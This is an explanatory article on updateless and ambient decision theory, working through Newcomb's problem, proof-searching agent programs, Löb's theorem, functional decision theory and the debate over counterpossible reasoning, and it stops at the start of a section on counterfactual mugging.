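# Updateless and ambient decision theory: choosing by what each option logically implies about utility

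## Agents as programs inside the world they act on

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that dates from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Ambient decision theory (ADT) is a variant that Vladimir Nesov named in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Anthropic decision theory and asymptotic decision theory are different theories with the same initials as ADT. Both UDT and ADT treat the agent as a computer program running inside a world that is itself a program or some other mathematical object. The agent works out what would follow for utility if its program returned each possible output, then returns the output with the best consequence. Later versions of UDT compare whole plans of action instead of single outputs. Much of the literature consists of blog posts and their comment threads, and it developed around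 a few decision problems that older theories seemed to get wrong.

### Expected utility and the two standard theories

Decision theory ranks acts by expected utility. It starts with a list of states the world might be in, exactly one of which is actual. Each pair of an act and a state has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

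The probability of each state may depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he will pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying raises the probability of passing. He needs the probability of each state *if* he performs the act, and that "if" means different things in the two main theories.

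Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,U(A \wedge S_i), \qquad P(S_i \mid A) = \frac{P(S_i \wedge A)}{P(A)}$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of a conditional:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(A > S_i)\,U(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here $A > S_i$ means "if the agent did A, then $S_i$ would obtain". Robert Stalnaker suggested the second formula in a 1972 letter. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later gave versions of CDT that build the causal facts into the states instead, which agree with Stalnaker's in ordinary cases.

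EDT and CDT disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the players are psychological twins who choose alike nine times in ten. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so a player should cooperate. Under CDT, the other player cooperates with some probability q that this player's act cannot change. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 3q + 1, so a player should defect whatever q is.

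Both formulas rank acts at the moment of acting, after the agent has updated its probabilities on everything it has observed. A *strategy* (many sources say "policy") maps every possible observation to an action. An agent that may see a red or a green light, and can go left or right, has two actions but four strategies: always left, always right, left only on red, and left only on green. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes a strategy as an input-output mapping *f* and assigns each *f* its own expected utility.

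### A choice that the code has already settled

Most models of choice put the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and Alexei can compare the results of different presses. A second character, Emmy, is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and she has no such function. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she takes only one, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

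UDT and ADT take Emmy's position and make it exact. Call the agent program agent(), or A() for short, and the world program world(), or U(). The world program contains the agent program or depends on it, and it returns the utility obtained. A very small world might be:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Neither world() nor agent() takes any input, so the code of each program alone determines its output. Nesov calls such programs constant programs. Replacing the call to agent() inside world() with the agent's own code leaves a single block of fixed code, so the call is not a setting that can be adjusted from outside.

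Suppose that agent() returns 1. Then "agent() returns 2" is a mathematical falsehood, like "7 is even", rather than a description of something that could have happened but didn't. A conditional that starts from such an impossibility is called a *counterpossible*. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of counterpossibles.

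The EDT formula fails here because an agent that knows its own code well enough to be certain it will return 1 gives the other action probability zero. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, conditioning on that action then requires dividing by zero.

CDT has a different weakness, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, illustrated in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to compute 123 × 456. By the standard rules for causal graphs, an observer who knows the exact starting state of each calculator should learn nothing about one from the other. Yet an observer who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows that the Venusian display shows the same number. Both results depend on the same fact of arithmetic, which a graph of physical causes leaves out. This omission matters for choice when the calculators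 are replaced by two copies of an agent program, because an agent that traces only physical causes will treat its copy's output as given while it deliberates about its own.

Dai distinguished two kinds of consequences that an agent's output can have. Computational consequences occur through every program that calls the agent's code and receives its answer. Logical consequences extend to programs that never call that code but contain something mathematically tied to it, such as a differently written subroutine that always gives the same answer, or one that gives only the first bit of it. Nesov argued that it is harmful for a problem statement to mark where the agent's action enters, because this draws attention to one route of influence and away from others that matter just as much. He thought the agent should be given only its own definition and the world's, and should work out the dependence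 between them itself.

Nesov explains what an agent can decide when the output of world() is already determined by its code. The agent can't necessarily work out that output. It also can't normally infer statements about its own decision, such as agent() = 1, but it can make them true or false as it likes. If it has established that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1000, then it can make world() = 1000 true by returning 1.

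### True implications and provable ones

Everything now hangs on "implies". In logic the plain conditional, or material implication, is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part false. Whenever the "if" part is false the whole is true, whatever comes after:

- If 7 is even, then 7 is prime. (True.)
- If 7 is even, then 7 is not prime. (Also true.)

So for any action the agent does not take, every statement of the form "if agent() takes this action, then utility is so much" is true. An agent that relied on true implications could therefore choose very badly. A commenter on Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) gave an example using the small world program above. Suppose the agent accepts that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1 and that agent() = 2 implies world() = 5. It compares 1 with 5, returns 2, and gets 5 when it could have had 1000. Both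 statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent, having accepted it, does not return 1. A reply in the same thread described the distinction between truth and provability as central to decision theory.

Proof is a stricter standard. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a machine can check any proof in it. The usual choice here is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can also express facts about programs, because one can encode a program as a number. It writes 1 as S0, "the successor of 0", and 2 as SS0, and its axioms for addition give a two-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

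- S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), because x + Sy = S(x + y).
- S(S0 + 0) = SS0, because x + 0 = x.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. One that does so is useless, because it then proves everything. Let it prove P and not-P, and take any Q at all:

- From P, infer "P or Q".
- From "P or Q" and not-P, infer Q.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this sort proves every truth of arithmetic. Assuming that PA is consistent, the contrast looks like this:

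- "1 + 1 = 2" is true, and PA proves it.
- "PA never proves 0 = 1" is true, and PA does not prove it.

For the small world program, PA proves that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1000 and that agent() = 2 implies world() = 5. Both proofs need only the code of world(). The perverse statement that agent() = 1 implies world() = 1 can't be proved from that code alone, because any proof would have to show that agent() does not return 1.

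When a program halts, one can turn the record of its run into a proof in PA of what it returned. In the discussion of *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov noted that the agent's actual action is therefore a theorem of the agent's own theory, yet the agent cannot prove it before acting. Suppose the agent proved early on that it would return 2. It could then derive that returning 1 implies any utility, however high. It would return 1 on that basis and so refute its own theorem. This cannot happen if the system is consistent and the agent has time left to reason.

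### Löb's theorem

An agent of this kind reasons about what programs will do, and one of those programs is its own search for proofs. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 governs such reasoning. Write □P for "PA proves P". In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols:

$$\text{if } PA \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } PA \vdash P$$

PA can also prove the theorem about itself, as the single formula □(□P → P) → □P.

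By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in PA, then P" only for statements P that it already proves, even though anyone who trusts PA would accept the implication for every P. If PA is consistent, for example, it does not prove 1 + 1 = 3, so it does not prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3" either. This matters for agents because a program that acts on the proofs it finds can make a statement about its own behaviour true by finding a proof of it. If PA can verify that the program does this for a statement P, then PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and therefore proves P, whether or not P is good for the agent.

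### From counterfactual mugging to ambient control

The ideas are older than their names. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces Dai's ideas back to mailing-list posts from 1999 onward, including a 2006 email he later called a "proto-UDT". It also lists a 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar approach by Joshua Von Korff.

The run of posts that produced UDT and ADT began on 19 March 2009 with Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. In it, a reliable predictor asks for $100 because a coin landed tails. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. By then Yudkowsky had a "timeless decision theory" that LessWrong's users discussed freely but he had not published. Dai opened his post of 13 August 2009 by saying there seemed little hope of the theory appearing soon, so he would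 try to put together an alternative from ideas already on the site and some of his own. His agent does not explicitly update on what it observes. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that judges what an output logically leads to, but did not specify how it works.

Six days later Yudkowsky published a summary of his own theory, which he condensed to "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems his theory left open. In February 2010 Dai revised UDT so that it chose among strategies. Yudkowsky's full paper also appeared that year.

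On 12 August 2010 Slepnev replaced the mathematical intuition with a search for formal proofs of what each output implies. He wrote that his formalization built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's theory. Nesov didn't publish his own post on ambient control until 5 September, after Slepnev had already built on the idea. Nesov chose the word "ambient" because the agent controls its environment from no particular location, but potentially from anywhere that facts about its decision bear on.

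### Two separable ideas

This history mixes two ideas. The first is to evaluate an option by what it logically implies about utility, given the definitions of the agent and the world. The second is to evaluate whole strategies by the prior, the probabilities held before any observation, without discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out. The LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* treats the first idea, logical control, and the second, the refusal to update, as separate aspects of UDT. It describes ADT as UDT with first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition module.

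Slepnev's agent chooses by what each action logically implies about utility, but it doesn't need to be updateless. It receives no observations, so it has nothing to update on, and its strategy is just an action.

An example from LessWrong's page on UDT shows the second without the first. Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him if he steals from her, and he steals a little. Carrying out the threat now would only leave her worse off, so CDT advises her to let it go. Retaliation may still be her best strategy when judged beforehand, provided that Bob can tell what sort of person she is and seldom steals from people who retaliate, because then she would seldom have to carry out the threat. Alice can calculate this with ordinary causal estimates of how Bob responds to her reputation, without any theorem about anybody's source code.

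## Newcomb's problem: an agent that searches for proofs about its own choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In it, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. She is gone by the time the agent chooses.

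Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. EDT treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the box being full, and its choice can no longer change whether the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. A good predictor expects this and leaves the box empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

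Defenders of two-boxing answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that one could invent a problem to reward any bad rule. For example, a predictor might give money to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision she expects, not to how the agent reaches it, so any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million.

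### The problem as a program

Slepnev used Newcomb's problem as his example in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. In his world program, the agent returns 1 to one-box and 2 to two-box:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same code with no input, so they return the same number and the predictor is never wrong. The payoffs that require a mistaken prediction, $0 and $1,001,000, cannot occur.

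The agent has the source code of world() and of itself. It works as follows:

1. Go through all proofs in a formal system such as PA, up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Collect every theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U is a number.
3. Return the A that appears with the largest U.

For this world program, two of the theorems are easy to prove. If agent()==1, both tests for agent()==2 fail, so box2 is 1000000 and world() returns 1000000 + 0. If agent()==2, both tests succeed, so box2 is 0 and world() returns 0 + 1000. Neither proof depends on the agent's source code, so both stay short however long that code is. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

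The search needs a length limit so that it ends, but the limit must be high enough to include these two proofs. One could write the algorithm in any ordinary programming language, but a commenter pointed out that trying every proof would be too slow even for this toy problem. Slepnev agreed that the scheme was "completely impractical". He thought a more realistic agent might take proofs from outside sources, such as books on game theory, and only check them.

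### Why the theorem it acts on comes true

The theorem "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" is true only because the agent returns 1, which makes the "if" part false. Returning 1 also makes the "if" part of "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" true, so world() must return 1,000,000.

A theorem such as "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000" would spoil this. It too would be true if the agent returned 1, but an agent that found it would return 2 instead. One commenter explained why the agent can't find such a theorem, assuming that the formal system is consistent and that the length limit leaves room for a few extra steps. Call the action that the agent returns x, and the other action y.

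- The record of the agent's run gives a proof that agent()==x. If the system also proved that agent()==x implies two different values of world(), it would prove that world() returns both, and so would be inconsistent. There is therefore only one provable value for x.
- Suppose that the agent found two different values for y. From these it could prove that agent()==y implies a contradiction, and hence that agent()==y implies any value at all, including one larger than the value for x. It would then have returned y, but it returned x. So the agent finds only one value for y as well.
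- The agent has found 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. By the previous two steps there are no others, so it returns 1.

Another commenter wondered why the agent can't go through the same argument itself. If it could, it would prove that it does not return 2, and could then prove that returning 2 implies $5,000,000. It can't because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Someone outside who trusts PA can therefore predict the agent's choice with an argument the agent cannot complete. The agent could also try to reach the same conclusion by writing out its own run as a proof, but that proof would have to cover the entire search and would normally be too long for the search to reach.

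Agents that search in other ways can still run into valid but misleading proofs. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) therefore starts with the chicken rule, which tells the agent to take any action that it proves it will not take. In *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), Benson-Tilsen showed that only this rule guarantees the best choice for one simple class of agents.

The consistency argument shows that the agent gets $1,000,000, but not that it *would have* got $1,000 by taking both boxes. A commenter on Slepnev's post doubted that the second claim has any clear meaning beyond the fact that the search finds the theorem. Nesov takes a similar view in *Controlling Constant Programs*. Each action seems to the agent to lead to its own consistent world, because the agent cannot prove which of its implications have false "if" parts. In fact, world()==1000 contradicts the definitions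 of the two programs. The alternative worlds are by-products of the agent's limited search, so the problem statement doesn't have to include them.

Slepnev hoped that results like this would one day make separate theories of counterfactual reasoning unnecessary. He added that his own result covered only an agent's reasoning about itself, and that an agent trying to reason about another in the same way would "fail miserably".

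### A predictor that is a different program

A much simpler method leads to the same choice in Slepnev's world program. Replacing both calls to agent() with 1 and running world() gives 1,000,000, while replacing both with 2 gives 1,000. When a commenter asked what the proofs added, Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much", but noted that his agent, unlike the simpler method, would notice if world() called some other program that provably returned the same value as agent().

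Nesov built his next example on exactly that case:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs agent2(). The agent knows that agent2() returns the same number as agent(), but the two programs need not look alike in any other way. An agent that searches world2() for its own name finds only one call. If it replaces that call with a constant and leaves everything else alone, it faces these payoffs:

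| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in place of agent() | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 2 in place of agent() | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Putting in 2 yields $1,000 more in either column, so the agent two-boxes. Since agent2() always matches agent(), it also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. This is the CDT argument again, with the two columns representing the cases where the box is full and where it is empty.

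The proof-searching agent can also use the fact that agent2() == agent(). If agent()==1, then agent2()==1, box2 is 1,000,000, and world2() returns 1,000,000. If agent()==2, then agent2()==2, box2 is 0, and world2() returns 1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. It never considers $0 or $1,001,000 as a result of its choice, because both contradict agent2() == agent().

The agent needs that equality to derive either implication. When it supposes that it returns 1, the code of world2() alone doesn't determine the value of box2, so the agent also needs some knowledge of agent2(). Nesov assumed that the agent had this knowledge. It may be much harder to get when the predictor has less computing power than the agent, which is a separate decision problem.

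In a further variant, the agent's action enters as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

This is still the same problem, as long as the value passed to world3() is whatever agent() returns. The parameter makes it tempting to vary the action while keeping the prediction fixed. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to define a program world3'() that takes no input and returns world3(agent()), and then to ignore where agent() was plugged into world3(). The resulting program is equivalent to world2().

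Nesov had already gone further in the comments on Slepnev's post. He described a world program that calls agent1() in one place and agent2() in the other, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). The world program never calls the agent's own code, but if the agent can prove that all three programs return the same value, it can still decide exactly as before. This is the purest form of ambient control, because the agent influences the world program only through what it can prove.

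### Moral arguments and preference

Nesov gives the name "moral argument" to a statement that justifies an action once the agent has proved it. For world2(), the moral argument for one-boxing is:

$$[agent()=1 \Rightarrow world2()=1000000] \wedge [agent()=2 \Rightarrow world2()=1000]$$

One of the two implications must have a false "if" part, but the agent doesn't know which until it acts. Its program returns 1 after finding the moral argument, but the agent doesn't infer from that argument that agent()==1. The step from argument to action is not an axiom or a rule of inference in the agent's formal system.

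A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested adding it as an axiom. The axiom would state that if one action implies more utility than another, the agent does not take the worse one. The suggestion looks harmless, but it makes the system inconsistent. Write A for the action and W for the output of world():

1. The code of world() gives A=1 ⇒ W=1,000,000 and A=2 ⇒ W=1,000.
2. By the new axiom, the agent does not take action 2.
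3. A=2 is now provably false, so it implies anything, including W=2,000,000.
4. Two million is more than one million. By the new axiom again, the agent does not take action 1.
5. The agent must take one of the two actions, so this is a contradiction.

A reply in the thread pointed out that outside observers can use the rule to check whether the agent is doing well, but the agent must not be able to use it in its own reasoning.

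Nesov also proposed reading world() as a calculation of one number, the utility actually obtained, rather than as a description of an environment and what might happen in it. The standard formulas for expected utility require a separate utility for every combination of an act and a state, most of which never occur. Here a single definition is enough, and the alternatives get their apparent value from the agent's moral arguments. Nesov calls this fixed definition of utility the agent's *preference*.

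It matters how a preference defines its number. Once the agent has one-boxed, world() returns 1,000,000, and so does this program:

```
def constant_world():
    return 1000000
```

The two programs have the same output, but the agent has something to decide only in world(). In constant_world(), both actions provably lead to 1,000,000. When a commenter suggested that a preference should depend only on the function a program computes, Nesov answered that a program without parameters computes just one constant. He wrote that what matters is how that constant is defined, "and not at all what that constant is". He also thought that a preference need not be a program and could instead be a set of axioms that specifies a number, even if no program could compute it.

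### A graph with a node for the agent's algorithm

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), reach one-boxing by changing a graph instead of searching for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Pearl's operation do(X = x) sets a node to a chosen value, cuts it off from its own causes and recalculates whatever lies downstream. In this notation CDT and FDT are:

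$$CDT(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid do(ACT = a),\, OBS = x\big)$$

$$FDT(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid do(FDT(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph, x is what it has observed and V is utility. The underlined expression is a node in the agent's model that represents the output of the agent's own algorithm on those inputs.

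In a CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the act to the opaque box, so changing the act doesn't change the box's contents. The FDT graph has arrows from the algorithm's node to both the act and the prediction. Setting that node to "one-box" makes the box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" makes it full with probability 0.01. The expected utility is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

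EDT gives the same numbers, but FDT does not take every correlation into account. In the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT advises smoking because the lesion, unlike an accurate prediction, does not depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it.

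All of this requires a graph that already shows what depends on the algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to start from an operator that supposes any logical sentence true and revises everything else to fit, but they did not know how to define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory. They called the discovery of such dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. Nesov's complaint about explicit dependence applies here, because someone has to draw the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction before FDT can recommend one-boxing.

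In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain why that arrow is hard to draw. A description of the world in terms of molecules has no node marked "the agent's algorithm". Another copy of the algorithm may be written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. An opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma might copy the agent's choice with 80% probability and do the opposite otherwise, so the graph would need a source of randomness as well as the algorithm. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's choice without referring to it, and it is unclear how a change at the agent's logical node should affect theirs.

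*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* presents Soares and Fallenstein's alternative, a version of proof search for single actions. The agent is A(), and the environment, which calculates the outcome, is E(). The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through the actions and returns the first action a for which PA proves that A() = a implies E() = o. The search has no limit on proof length, so it needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program.

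On Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the algorithm first looks for a proof that some action implies $1,001,000. If PA proved this, the agent would take that action and E() would return $1,001,000. But PA also proves that the same action implies $1,000,000 or $1,000, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the algorithm therefore finds no such proof and moves on to $1,000,000, where it finds the proof for one-boxing. The algorithm isn't told where in E() the predictor is, because locating it is part of the proof.

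The graph has an advantage when the predictor makes mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein warn that proof search has trouble in random environments, where an action may not provably lead to any one outcome. If the error rate is known, the world program can simply return the average payoff. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the program would return 990,000 if the agent one-boxes and 11,000 if it two-boxes. This does not help when the agent is unsure how a predictor's code relates to its own, because no theorem then gives it an average to use.

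Proof search also goes wrong when the algorithm evaluates some other program's options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, so "the program returns Med" implies every outcome, including the one worth 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it reports that Med is the program's best option. Slepnev had predicted this sort of failure.

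The algorithm avoids this mistake when the program under evaluation is itself. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that the action implies the best outcome. The algorithm would then return either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. In the second case the agent gets the best outcome, so the mistake does no harm.

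### The dispute over impossible suppositions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and asked for major revisions, published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that FDT tells agents to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return, without explaining how to work out what would then be probable. He compares this with a proof by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars, because anything follows from a contradiction.

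The proof-based theory specifies that supposing agent()==2 means taking it as a premise in PA and seeing what follows about utility. The difference between truth and provability helps an agent that reasons about itself, although Schwarz remarks in passing that it would not help FDT. In Newcomb's problem, Soares and Fallenstein's agent one-boxes, but PA does not prove that it won't two-box, so the false premise that it two-boxes does not imply everything. Schwarz's remark is more nearly right for Slepnev's agent, whose entire run PA can record. PA proves that this agent will not two-box, and therefore proves every statement of the form "if the agent two-boxes, then X", however absurd X is. The agent avoids being misled only because it stops searching before it reaches those proofs.

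So the proof-based theory answers the charge of vagueness, but only from the agent's own position. An observer who has seen Slepnev's agent take one box and reasons in PA from its complete code can prove, for any sum, that two-boxing would have brought the agent that sum, so these proofs are useless to the observer. Most philosophers want an account of "what would have happened" that gives the agent and the observer the same answer.

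Schwarz also asked why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose instead that it is the sort that picks A when it faces this problem. That supposition is contingent (it could be true or false), since some possible agents do pick A. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar idea in their 2017 paper. They imagine a theory, FDT′, under which an agent asks how it would do if it used some other function f instead of its actual function d. But the predictor has predicted d. To make the prediction match the act, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d behaves as if d gave the same answer as f, which is again impossible.

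Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "my decision algorithm" refers to. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* distinguishes two readings. On the *de re* reading, the phrase always refers to the function the agent actually runs, and the supposition is impossible. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers to whichever function the agent runs in the situation being considered, so the supposition is contingent. In that situation, a predictor who studied the agent would have studied one running a different function and predicted accordingly. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the contingent reading is enough to give FDT its answer in Newcomb's problem. In his view, the impossible reading matters only for agents that are certain which function they run. Few people are, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be.

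Nesov's world2() is a hard case for the contingent reading. Its predictor is a particular piece of code, agent2(), which did not come about by studying the agent. If another program replaces agent(), agent2() still returns the same value, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. Getting one-boxing requires changing agent2() as well, and replacing every copy of the agent's code won't do this, because agent2() need not resemble agent(). Schwarz's suggestion works well when the predictor learned about the agent by observing it, but when only mathematics connects the two, the contingent supposition needs a further rule about what else to change. Proof search supplies the connection without such a rule.

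*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, tries to provide such a rule. To work out what would follow if a function f gave the answer b, it replaces f with a different function f′ that does give b, in every process linked to f, so that the imagined world contains no contradiction. The post leaves open how similar f′ must be to f, and the method still needs a model of which processes are linked. The post describes proof-based methods as tricks for acting as though one had forgotten something without forgetting it. That is a fair description of Slepnev's agent, which has all the information that determines its choice but does not derive the choice from it.

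The two kinds of supposition can also lead to different recommendations. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz finds this strange, and attributes it to supposing something about what FDT recommends to everyone. If the man supposes only that *he* is the kind of agent who stays childless, his father's decision can stay the same. A proof-based agent would also choose to have children if it could prove that its father's program returned the same output as its own, because the father would then play the same role as agent2().

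Schwarz also worries that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood would have beliefs that break the laws of probability, because it is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. The proof-based agent avoids this problem by not using probabilities, but Soares and Fallenstein expect the problem to return in any version that maximizes expected utility, because such a version would have to condition on A() taking a value that it does not take. Kocurek proposes to separate the logical words that a theorist uses to describe an agent from those that the agent uses in its own reasoning. Supposing something impossible then amounts to reinterpreting the agent's words, and the theorist can still describe its beliefs with ordinary probabilities. The theorist still needs a way to tell reasonable reinterpretations from unreasonable ones, and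 Kocurek says this depends on the context.

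## Counterfactual mugging: deciding as if the observation had not been made

The agent in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem learns nothing before it chooses, but in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* the agent first learns that it has lost a coin toss. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the agent loses, Omega asks it for $100. If the agent wins, Omega pays it $10,000, provided Omega predicts that it would have handed over the $100 after losing. The agent learns of the toss and these rules only after it has lost.

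Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being unwilling has an expected value of zero. After a losing toss, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent could not make arrangements in advance and will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so even if physics produces many parallel worlds, it lands on the losing side in nearly all of them, and almost no other version of the agent collects the prize.

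### Dai's rule for choosing an output

Dai used the problem as his first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what people now call UDT 1.0. His agent program S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. S has three things to work with:

- a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, …⟩ that it cares about;
- a utility function U on lists of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where E1 is the full record of how P1 runs, E2 the record of how P2 runs, and so on;
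- the mathematical intuition module, which supplies a probability distribution P_Y over those lists for each possible output Y.

The distribution P_Y describes how the world programs are likely to run if S returns Y when its input is X. S returns the output that maximizes the expected utility:

$$Y^* = \underset{Y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum P_Y(\langle E_1, E_2, \dots\rangle)\; U(\langle E_1, E_2, \dots\rangle)$$

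Often the agent's preferences about one world program don't depend on what happens in another. The utility function is then a weighted sum of separate utilities, one for each program, and each program's fixed weight serves as its prior probability. An ordinary agent would use the observation X to set some of these weights to zero and scale up the rest. S keeps the weights fixed and uses X only to find where its answer to X makes a difference. Dai described taking an expectation over mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder, since nobody knew the right way to handle such uncertainty.

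UDT 1.0 chooses an output only for the input it has received, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole strategy. The difference doesn't matter here, because Omega asks for money only if the coin lands one way.

Dai's program for the mugging makes heads the losing side. In a slightly condensed form, it is:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give $100":
        balance = 0
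    if coin == "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
        balance = 10100
```

The two worlds, P("heads") and P("tails"), each have weight 0.5. Let utility equal the final balance, and suppose first that Omega's prediction is always right. If S pays, it ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, so paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so refusing is worth 100, which is less than paying by Nesov's figure of $4,950.

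Omega doesn't have to be nearly this good. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Then:

$$EU(\text{pay}) - EU(\text{refuse}) = 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000\,(p-q) = 5{,}000\,(p-q) - 50$$

Paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. For example, it is better if the predictor expects payment from 52% of those who would pay and from 50% of those who wouldn't. S has to estimate p and q by examining Omega_Predict, and Dai left the method of estimation to the mathematical intuition module.

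An agent that first updated on seeing heads would assign tails a probability of zero. It would refuse to pay, because paying would leave it with $0 and refusing would leave it with $100.

### Bayesian prediction without an update

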